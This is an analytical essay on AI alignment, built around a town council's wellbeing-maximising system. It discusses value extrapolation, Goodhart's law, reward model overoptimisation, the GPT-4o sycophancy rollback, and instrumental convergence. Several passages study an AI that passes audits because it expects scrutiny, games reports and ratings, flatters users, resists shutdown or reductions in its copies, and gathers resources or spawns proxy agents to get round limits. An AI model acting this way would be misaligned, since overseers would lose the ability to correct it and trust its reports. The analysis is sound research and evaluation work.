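Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally would, doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible. The true explanation may well be more complicated, since it has to describe human biases as well as human wants. Someone therefore has to add assumptions, for example that a resident who says she regrets buying the cards is giving evidence about what she wants. The helicopter researchers could assume that a skilled pilot was flying well, but the council can't assume that residents handle gambling, loneliness or sleep as skilfully, because many of them need help with these.

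### Asking what people would want on reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to count what people would want if they knew more. This follows Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*. He imagined a system that would model people and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. This is an indirect specification, meaning that the programmers write a procedure for finding the goal rather than the goal itself. Its great attraction is that the programmers' moral mistakes need not become permanent.

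Suppose the system extrapolates the wishes of a town's 10,000 residents and finds that 9,700 would want the clinic, while 5,500 would want the bypass and 4,500 would want to keep the meadow. It builds only the clinic if it requires 90% agreement, but adds the bypass if it requires a bare majority. The residents' extrapolated wishes about clinics and roads don't determine the threshold, so the council still has to choose one.

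The council also has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky proposed starting with all living humans. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that including all of them gives people less reason to fight over who controls the AI. But under Yudkowsky's proposal, animals, future people and digital minds matter only as far as present humans would care about them on reflection. If digital minds' own wishes also counted directly, copies could again outvote the residents.

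Extrapolated wishes may also fail to converge. A resident who spends years with Pearce's arguments might become a hedonist, but might not if she had first read Yudkowsky on the fragility of value. The procedure needs a rule for the order in which people learn things, and different rules could give different results. It also needs a rule for how much an extrapolated person can change before her wishes are no longer the resident's own. Yudkowsky wanted the system to hold back where wishes diverge. That is a fairly safe failure, but a system that found little agreement would do little for anyone.

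Nobody has turned the idea into a working procedure, and its supporters may not need one soon. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) reads it as a hope for a world that has solved every part of alignment, not as the minimum needed to avoid human extinction. He quotes Yudkowsky to similar effect. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks we can't expect existing techniques to produce even an AI that refrains from killing almost everyone, rather than because of the difficulty of perfect goals.

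### Writing the goal down for a language model

AI companies now describe good conduct in ordinary prose and use these descriptions to train their models. Hibbard distrusted written laws in 2001 because applying them takes judgement, but a language model can supply some of that judgement. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec.

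Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. It also tells them not to pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power as ends in themselves.

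If a council followed this approach, there would be no total that the system could raise by adding new minds, which removes the most direct route to Plan B. The system could still reach Plan B by seeking computing power as a means to another goal, because OpenAI's instruction covers only seeking it as an end in itself. The council would have to say how many data centres the system may use and who has to approve another.

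The prose also leaves much open to interpretation. "Flourishing" could mean pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods, and a test of what people would endorse on reflection raises the same questions about extrapolation as Yudkowsky's proposal. Today's models will usually interpret such terms sensibly, because they learned them from people who used them sensibly. But a document shapes a model only through training, in which the company turns it into examples, ratings and rewards. The model may learn the conduct the company described, or only whatever the training happened to reward.

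### Understanding a value and holding it

Barnett thinks language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He argues that they used to regard two tasks as hard: writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about that function. In his view GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had come close to solving the first task, because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer.

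Barnett has textual evidence for this history. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares, of MIRI, warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its program might match human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Looking back on his argument a year later, Barnett wrote that language models generally do what users mean, unlike the machines in the older thought experiments, which followed a flawed instruction to its literal extreme. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

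Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He stressed the complexity of values because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, which are separate from its predictions. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful in the machine but wouldn't remove the obstacle to building it.

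Yudkowsky's older writings give some support to both sides. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. Language models have clearly made that easier, so Barnett's reading is fair. But Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard in 2006 that a machine does not check its code against the programmers' wishes, and better communication does not answer that point.

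The council could tell a powerful planner to do whatever a good language model approves of. The instruction is short and the model's judgement is decent, but the planner would search for whatever the model approves of, including its mistakes. Sceptics raise an objection that is easier to answer. They reply that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also short, and nobody expects it to make a superintelligence safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the plan, whereas a language model could be part of the planner and follow its reasoning throughout.

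Another argument is that a system might understand people without caring about them, because failed predictions can correct false beliefs but not bad preferences. If the town's system misjudges how many people take the bus, its forecasts fail and it can learn from the failure. But its forecasts can be perfect even if it cares about high ratings and not about the residents. Critics answer that training can correct preferences too, because developers can penalise bad choices just as they penalise bad predictions.

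How well that works depends on what the developers can see. Suppose training consists of 10,000 tasks, and in 9,800 of them the plan that raises ratings also improves lives. In the other 200 the two conflict, for example because a cheerful leaflet just before the survey would raise ratings and help nobody. If the developers spot all 200 and mark the leaflets down, training pushes against the wrong goal 200 times. If they spot none, a system that aims for high ratings does at least as well as one that aims to improve lives. A third system might have a different goal and behave well on all 10,000 tasks because it expects scrutiny. If it and a system that aims to improve lives each pass an audit 99% of the time, the audit would not help the council tell them apart.

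Heylighen would probably dismiss the third system. He argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive towards self-preservation or dominance because, unlike animals, they did not evolve by keeping themselves alive. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot has hidden ambitions. The argument is weaker for a system that developers train further with rewards on long tasks and then leave in charge of a town for years, because the further training could produce lasting aims that the original training on text did not.

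People also disagree about how precisely a system has to hold the right goal. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares considers how to design an AI that purely maximises the amount of diamond. People respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but he thinks these methods reveal little about how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one objective. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike those in their training. An AI with strange motives might be reliable in the same way, but the essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

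### Evolution as a guide to training

Humans are the standard example of understanding a goal without holding it. Barnett quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda's observation that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. Yudkowsky and Soares make the comparison between evolution and AI training central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* summarises it, evolution optimised humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet they are content to use condoms, so there is little reason to expect that training a language model will go better. Gradient descent, the method behind most such training, adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps that improve its score.

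The essay proposes selective breeding as a closer comparison, because developers decide what to reward. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can look for gentleness and breed the gentlest ones, which natural selection cannot do. This correction is fair, but it does not remove the worry entirely, because breeders of flat-faced dogs got the faces they selected for along with breathing problems they had not wanted.

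Quintin Pope, another critic, thinks the analogy gets the cause wrong (*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, 2023). Evolution acted on genomes, which shaped the brain's reward system, and people then learned from their own experiences. They like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, not because they became clever and turned against their original goal. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. That is sound advice when the trainers can recognise a bad action, but it helps less with the 200 conflicts they may have missed.

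In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope points to another difference between evolution and AI training. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and human abilities grew suddenly once culture let people pass on a great deal of knowledge. Developers do not discard what their models have learned every generation, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden leap. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that fully explaining a historical case does not make it useless as evidence, and that such a strict standard would rule out most comparisons with the past. Pope's argument concerns how fast abilities grow, so even if he is right, a system can still acquire the wrong goal slowly.

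Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. Language models already have concepts of wellbeing and consent before developers train them to behave well. This seems to me the most important difference between the two cases, because a goal is easier to teach to a learner that already has the concept. But models also have concepts of approval, ratings and passing tests, and training can teach them to pursue those instead.

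Some critics deny that evolution failed at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges it by the enormous success of the human species, and notes that people have used forerunners of the condom for at least 5,000 years. If so, newly intelligent humans did not suddenly start defying evolution through contraception. But the long history suggests that people never wanted children every time they wanted sex, and for most of the past they lacked reliable ways to prevent pregnancy.

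In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one speaker predicts that the first superintelligence's goals will be nothing like what its makers trained it for. The other replies that engineers train systems for specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Evolution shows that optimising hard for one result can produce minds that want something else. But it is a single case that differs from training in several known ways, so it cannot be used to judge how often each speaker will be right.

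The example is also mildly encouraging for anyone who fears pure replicators, because billions of years of selection for copying produced beings who often choose fewer children and more comfortable lives. That may not last, since selection favours people who want large families, to the extent that they pass on that desire.

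## Checking the measure of wellbeing under strong optimisation

However the council conveys its goal, it will probably keep using the annual survey to judge how the system is doing. The ratings used to be a decent guide, since residents who answered 8 mostly had better lives than residents who answered 4. But that was when nobody was trying very hard to raise the ratings. A strong optimiser searches through plans that no council has tried and picks whichever scores highest, so it is unusually likely to find one that produces high ratings without high wellbeing.

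The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. The law alone doesn't help an evaluator much, because the link can break in different ways and a check that catches one can miss another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

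### Four ways for ratings and lives to come apart

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the system pilots 100 small schemes and keeps the one that raises ratings most. The schemes' real effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and random survey error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The winner will typically seem to have raised ratings by about 1.25 points. Real differences account for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36%, so the council should expect a true gain of about 0.45 points.

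Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind because every inexact measure has it. It is also the mildest, since the council can correct for it with arithmetic and the scheme with the best result is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which yields players who are better than average but probably not the best.

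Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone checked it. Suppose residents now go to between zero and five social events a month, and the survey suggests that each event adds about 0.3 points to their wellbeing, but the true effect of *c* events is 0.4*c* − 0.02*c*² points. At five events, both formulas give 1.5 points. At 20, the council's formula predicts 6 points but the true effect is zero, and at 30 the residents are 6 points worse off. The council's formula was too simple, but a correct formula can also fail if a different process takes over at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. In the town, a rating of 10 has always come from a good life, but a drug that makes people answer 10 to everything would produce that rating whether or not their lives were good.

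In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Residents who take evening classes tend to be happier, mostly because people with free time both take classes and enjoy life more. If the council uses enrolment as its measure, the system can enrol everybody, which raises the figure but uses up their free time. More crudely, it could raise survey scores without changing residents' lives by moving the survey to a sunny Saturday in June.

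Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose the council pays clinics a bonus for every patient whose rating rises from below 4 to above 6. A clinic can earn the bonus by encouraging patients to give a low first rating. Manheim and Garrabrant name such cases after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. This kind of gaming can happen without a bonus if the agent knows how the council will choose. A system whose goal is to have its contract renewed, and which has learned that the council reads only the annual report, can favour projects that will look good in the report.

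*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful and questions whether the original law was about the regressional kind. The second criticism seems right to me, because in the regressional case the link between measure and goal weakens but doesn't collapse.

The distribution of a measure's errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result.

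### Whatever the measure omits becomes raw material

Even a noiseless measure can fail if it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes share a constraint, so past some point, having more of one means having less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one, and the robot maximises the proxy.

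Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because if an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it a little and using the slack this creates to increase a counted attribute, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off:

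- Changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Formally, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, true utility eventually drops below any level you name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it. The first condition is also necessary, because if it fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

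In the town, for example, health care, social life and green space share a budget of 30 units of land, money and staff time. True utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The council's measure covers health care and social life but not green space.

| Health care, social life, green space | Proxy | True utility |
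| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4, 22 | 4.00 | 8.69 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 7.48 | 8.90 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

If the town starts with a great deal of green space and little else, true utility at first rises from 8.69 to 9.49 as the system moves resources into clinics and clubs. As the system continues in the same direction, the proxy keeps rising but true utility falls to 7.75. The early gain was not evidence that continuing would help.

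The loss stops there because a good with nothing spent on it adds zero. If utility is instead the sum of the goods' natural logarithms, an equal split gives 6.91. Leaving 0.001 units for green space and sharing the rest equally gives about −1.5, and the total falls without limit as green space approaches zero. A logarithm is a reasonable way to model a good that people cannot do without, such as breathable air.

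Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to recommendation systems, which rank posts or videos. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but includes only the first two in the measure because the others are harder to quantify. All four compete for users' limited attention. As the system optimises this measure, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the measure.

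This explains much of the pull towards resources. Green space ends at zero because it occupies land that the system can use for something the measure counts. The budget stays at 30 only while the system cannot add to it. The measure also omits the neighbouring valley's farmland, the residents' savings and the next town's electricity. If the system could take another 30 units from them, the proxy would rise from 7.75 to 10.95. The molecular smileys are the extreme case, since a count of smiles leaves out everything else.

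This argument depends heavily on the shared constraint. If residents need parks to stay healthy, a measure that includes health will protect some parks. If the omitted good uses nothing that the system could use, the system gains nothing by reducing it. So the council should check whether anything it has left out competes for land, money, energy or attention with the things it has counted. If the system is very capable, there will usually be competition, because it can find more uses for things.

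Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regular revision can help. Their rule is to measure the goods where one more unit would currently add most. With health care, social life and green space at 4, 4 and 22, an extra unit of health care or social life adds about 0.25 to true utility and an extra unit of green space adds 0.11, so the council's measure is the right one. At 14, 14 and 2, green space adds 0.35 and the other two add 0.13 each, so the council should have changed its measure well before this point. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the town slowly compared with how often the council steps in, and leaves the council free to change the measure.

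### How far a learned measure can go

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect measure of quality. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the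 results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern researchers call *overoptimisation*.

They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original with *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is than the original to give a certain answer, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*) when they generated *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest. When they used reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself, the gold score followed *d*(α − β log *d*). The constants α and β depend on the proxy.

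If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.3, choosing the best of 43 answers gives the highest gold score, 0.83 above the starting point. Choosing the best of about 180,000 cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

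The experiment also leaves out the gap that matters most to the council, between what people choose and what is good for them, because the gold model stands in for people's choices. In the town, even a perfect prediction of everyone's survey answers could be wrong about their wellbeing.

These were GPT-3 models, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, finds the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Evaluators that reason better do not necessarily resist overoptimisation better. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each additional round helps less. Under Gao and colleagues' formula and some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred.

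Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra training data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

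A plain logarithm fitted some runs with noisy labels about as well, so the slowness is more certain than the exact curve. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they have not yet tested the law on models trained by reinforcement learning.

They advise letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller divergence wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. So ten times as many survey answers would justify a system that departs only slightly further from familiar plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, an agent that optimises over a large enough set of outcomes brings about a catastrophe with high probability.

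### When a penalty for unusual behaviour helps

Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that increases with the new model's KL divergence from the original model. They want the new model's answers to stay close to the original's because they expect the reward model to be most reliable there. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

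An error distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Suppose a reward model scores the town system's plans, and most plans score near zero, but one plan in a million is worthless and gets 10,000 points by mistake. If training makes such plans come up once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10, while the divergence is only about 0.006. Now suppose that one plan in a billion is worthless and gets a million points by mistake. If training makes these plans come up once in ten thousand, the average score rises by about 100, with a divergence of about 0.001. The rarer mistake raises the score more for a smaller penalty, though neither kind of plan benefits the residents.

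Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a new model can reach any average score, however high, while diverging as little as you like from the original model. If true utility has a light tail, the new model's true utility then ends up no better than the original's.

If the errors have a light tail, making a rare mistake more common adds little to the average. If the one-in-a-million mistake were worth only 5 points, making it a thousand times more common would add 0.005. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty enough makes true utility as high as you like if both the errors and true utility have light tails, the errors are independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit.

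Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough that the errors average out to zero. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad plans exactly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre plans that the model greatly overrates.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for text that one of the models would wrongly give a very high score. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Using the most effective text they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for a divergence of more than 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

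This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't give a better true score for the same KL divergence.

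A limit on the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. The council's score is limited if it keeps both the ten-point scale and the register of names. Without the register, a plan that filled data centres with software minds that feel nothing could earn a practically unlimited number of undeserved points. Limits have a drawback when real stakes are extreme, though. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a share-trading system's rewards are capped, a loss beyond the limit doesn't reduce its reward any further, however large the loss is.

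### User approval in place of user benefit

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

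OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

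A small example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a resident asks whether she should put her savings into a bakery with a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and approval has 30%, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. If each has half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though neither answer has changed and the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

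Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its launch process. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

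OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was sycophantic, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Such feedback can be positive for a month even if the user is worse off at the end of it.

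This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company had combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much the buttons contributed. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

### What an evaluator should look for

The clearest sign is a measure that keeps improving while an independent one stalls or falls. The council could hire interviewers to spend an afternoon with randomly chosen residents and judge how their lives are going, without seeing their survey answers. It could then let the system optimise harder in some districts than in others. In four similar districts, the system might choose the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate plans, with results like these:

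| Plans considered | Average survey rating | Average interview rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 5.9 |

If the council used only the survey, it would choose the last district's plan, but the interviews are a reason to stop at around 100 plans. The widening gap between the survey and interview ratings is a warning even before the interview ratings start to fall. The council must keep the interview results away from the system, because they become part of the proxy once the system optimises them too.

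An evaluator should also check whether a few plans account for most of the improvement. If 1% of them do, the errors may have a heavy tail, and someone should examine those plans by hand before anyone trusts the average. The evaluator should be equally suspicious of results far outside the council's records. If no town has ever averaged above 8 and this one's reported average is 9.5, the council has never checked what a score that high means.

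Someone should keep a list of things that residents value but the survey leaves out, especially those that use land, money, energy or time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that several of them will fall steadily while ratings climb. The evaluator should also take vague complaints seriously, since OpenAI's testers noticed something its measurements had missed. A complaint that the town "feels wrong" is a reason to design a new test before the system expands.

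Some of the interviews should be on dates the system cannot predict. If residents seem happiest every May, when the survey runs, and less happy by July, the system is probably improving the survey results rather than residents' wellbeing. A capable system might also learn to recognise the interviewers, so the more it knows about how the council carries out these checks, the weaker the evidence from good results.

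## Checking whether the goal gives reasons to gather resources and make copies

The council can use interviews on unpredictable dates to check whether high ratings still go with good lives, but not to predict how much land, money and computing power the system would want in order to raise those ratings, or how many copies of itself it would choose to run. To predict that, the council has to examine the goal and work out how a capable planner could use more resources and copies to advance it. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a planner some use for more resources. Others have since tried to prove or refute this, and their disagreements help show which features of a goal matter.

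### The two original arguments

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, sets out to show that systems with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the argument in steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.
2. An improvement to its own software or hardware helps it for the rest of its existence, so it will want to improve itself. A careless change could alter its goal for just as long, so it will first study its own design and state its goal precisely.
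3. It will remove inconsistencies from its preferences. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its energy travelling in circles. A fully consistent system acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical score, which economists call a utility function.
4. It will protect this utility function, because a future version with a different goal would do less for the present one.
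5. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't pursue its goal when it is off.
6. It will gather space, time, energy and matter, because almost every goal goes better with more of them, and it has no built-in reason to care who loses them.

The step about consistency is the most doubtful. Omohundro concedes that rivals and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that someone is currently exploiting. But he expects a self-improving system to remove every weakness it can foresee, unless that would take too many resources. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that expects no one to exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that Omohundro cites people who want to improve themselves as evidence but ignores the many who don't.

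The argument doesn't need that step if people build consistent maximisers themselves. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, expects them to, because military and economic pressures favour systems that act roughly rationally. The town's council ordered a maximiser, so the system didn't have to improve itself into one.

Bostrom's version is simpler. He claims that survival, keeping its final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources would each raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Each has conditions. For example, survival matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

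His argument about resources is the one that implies unlimited growth. With mature technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy into computers, defences or backups. Getting more would also become much easier, because a single self-reproducing spacecraft could begin settling a large part of the universe. So even an agent whose goal concerned only its home planet could have reason to acquire resources beyond it, to build stronger defences and to run computers that worked out better uses for the planet. Similarly, a system whose goal covers only what happens inside the town boundary could still have reason to acquire the next town's electricity.

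Bostrom limits this conclusion to an agent that can expand using very few resources and has no serious rivals. For an agent that lacks the technology or faces competitors of similar strength, expansion may not be worth the resources it takes. The town's system starts out in this weaker position. While the council controls the system's budget, keeping the council content helps the system get higher ratings. Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of cooperation, because an agent that cooperates only as a means to its goal will stop as soon as something else serves that goal better.

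### When another copy is worth making

How much an agent gains from copying itself depends first on how its goal counts the copies' work. According to an article on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot may want to replicate "depending on how its values are encoded". If the robot's goal is for as much good chess as possible to be played, every copy adds games. If only the original's games count, a copy is useful just as an assistant or a spare.

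Copies can provide backup, labour and speed. Backup requires few of them. For the council's system, the second data centre added 3,600 points, the third 360 and the fourth 36. If the system can restart from a stored file without much delay, the spare copies don't need to run. The need for backup therefore explains a few dormant copies in distant places much better than a million active ones.

Labour is different, because an extra worker stays useful as long as there is work that serves the goal. Speed matters when the goal has a deadline or early gains lead to further gains. Omohundro argues that a system will prefer to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. But copies don't speed up everything. Ten copies can interview residents ten times as fast as one, but they can't make a newly planted wood grow faster.

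Making copies also has downsides. Suppose each copy of the town's system does work worth 1,000 points a year. The council spends money on computing power for each copy that could have bought services worth 300 points. For each pair of copies, the effort to avoid duplicating or undoing each other's work takes away another 20 points. When *n* copies are already running, another one adds 1,000 − 300 − 20*n* points. The 35th copy adds 20 points and the 36th adds nothing, so the system stops at 35. If better software reduces the coordination loss to 2 points a pair, the system stops at 350.

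The copies might also develop different goals, perhaps because they learn from different districts. If each new copy has a 1% chance of acquiring another goal and then doing 50,000 points of damage, the expected loss per copy is 500 points, and the system stops at 10 copies. If the chance is 1.4%, it makes none. A system that can't yet copy its goal reliably therefore has a reason to make fewer copies, but more reliable copying would remove that reason.

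Bostrom suggests that software agents may care little about preserving any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing their goal. If 35 copies trusted one another completely, 34 could accept being switched off whenever the work ran out. Omohundro expects replicated systems to go on protecting themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The two views are compatible because they assume different levels of trust. The less certain a copy is that the others share its goal, the more reason it has to resist when the council tries to reduce their number.

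An evaluator should count everything that works for the goal under the system's direction, because counting only exact copies would miss part of the growth. Omohundro notes that a system can create proxy agents to promote its goal, and that a system forbidden to modify itself might build them to do what it cannot. If the council allows only one copy, the system may commission fifty smaller programs or hire a consultancy.

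### The theorem about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A simple example shows the main idea. An agent must choose between two doors. One door leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the agent choose among three. The agent knows what is behind both doors and cares only about which outcome it gets.

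Suppose we assign each of the four outcomes a random reward, using the same method for each and allowing no ties. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are behind the second door. An agent that always chooses the best outcome will therefore take the second door three times in four, even though nobody designed it to prefer having more options. If 99 outcomes were behind the second door and one behind the first, it would take the second door 99 times in a hundred.

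The result doesn't depend on any particular way of drawing the rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The largest number is behind the first door in 6 of these and behind the second in 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, comparing how many rearrangements of the rewards favour each choice.

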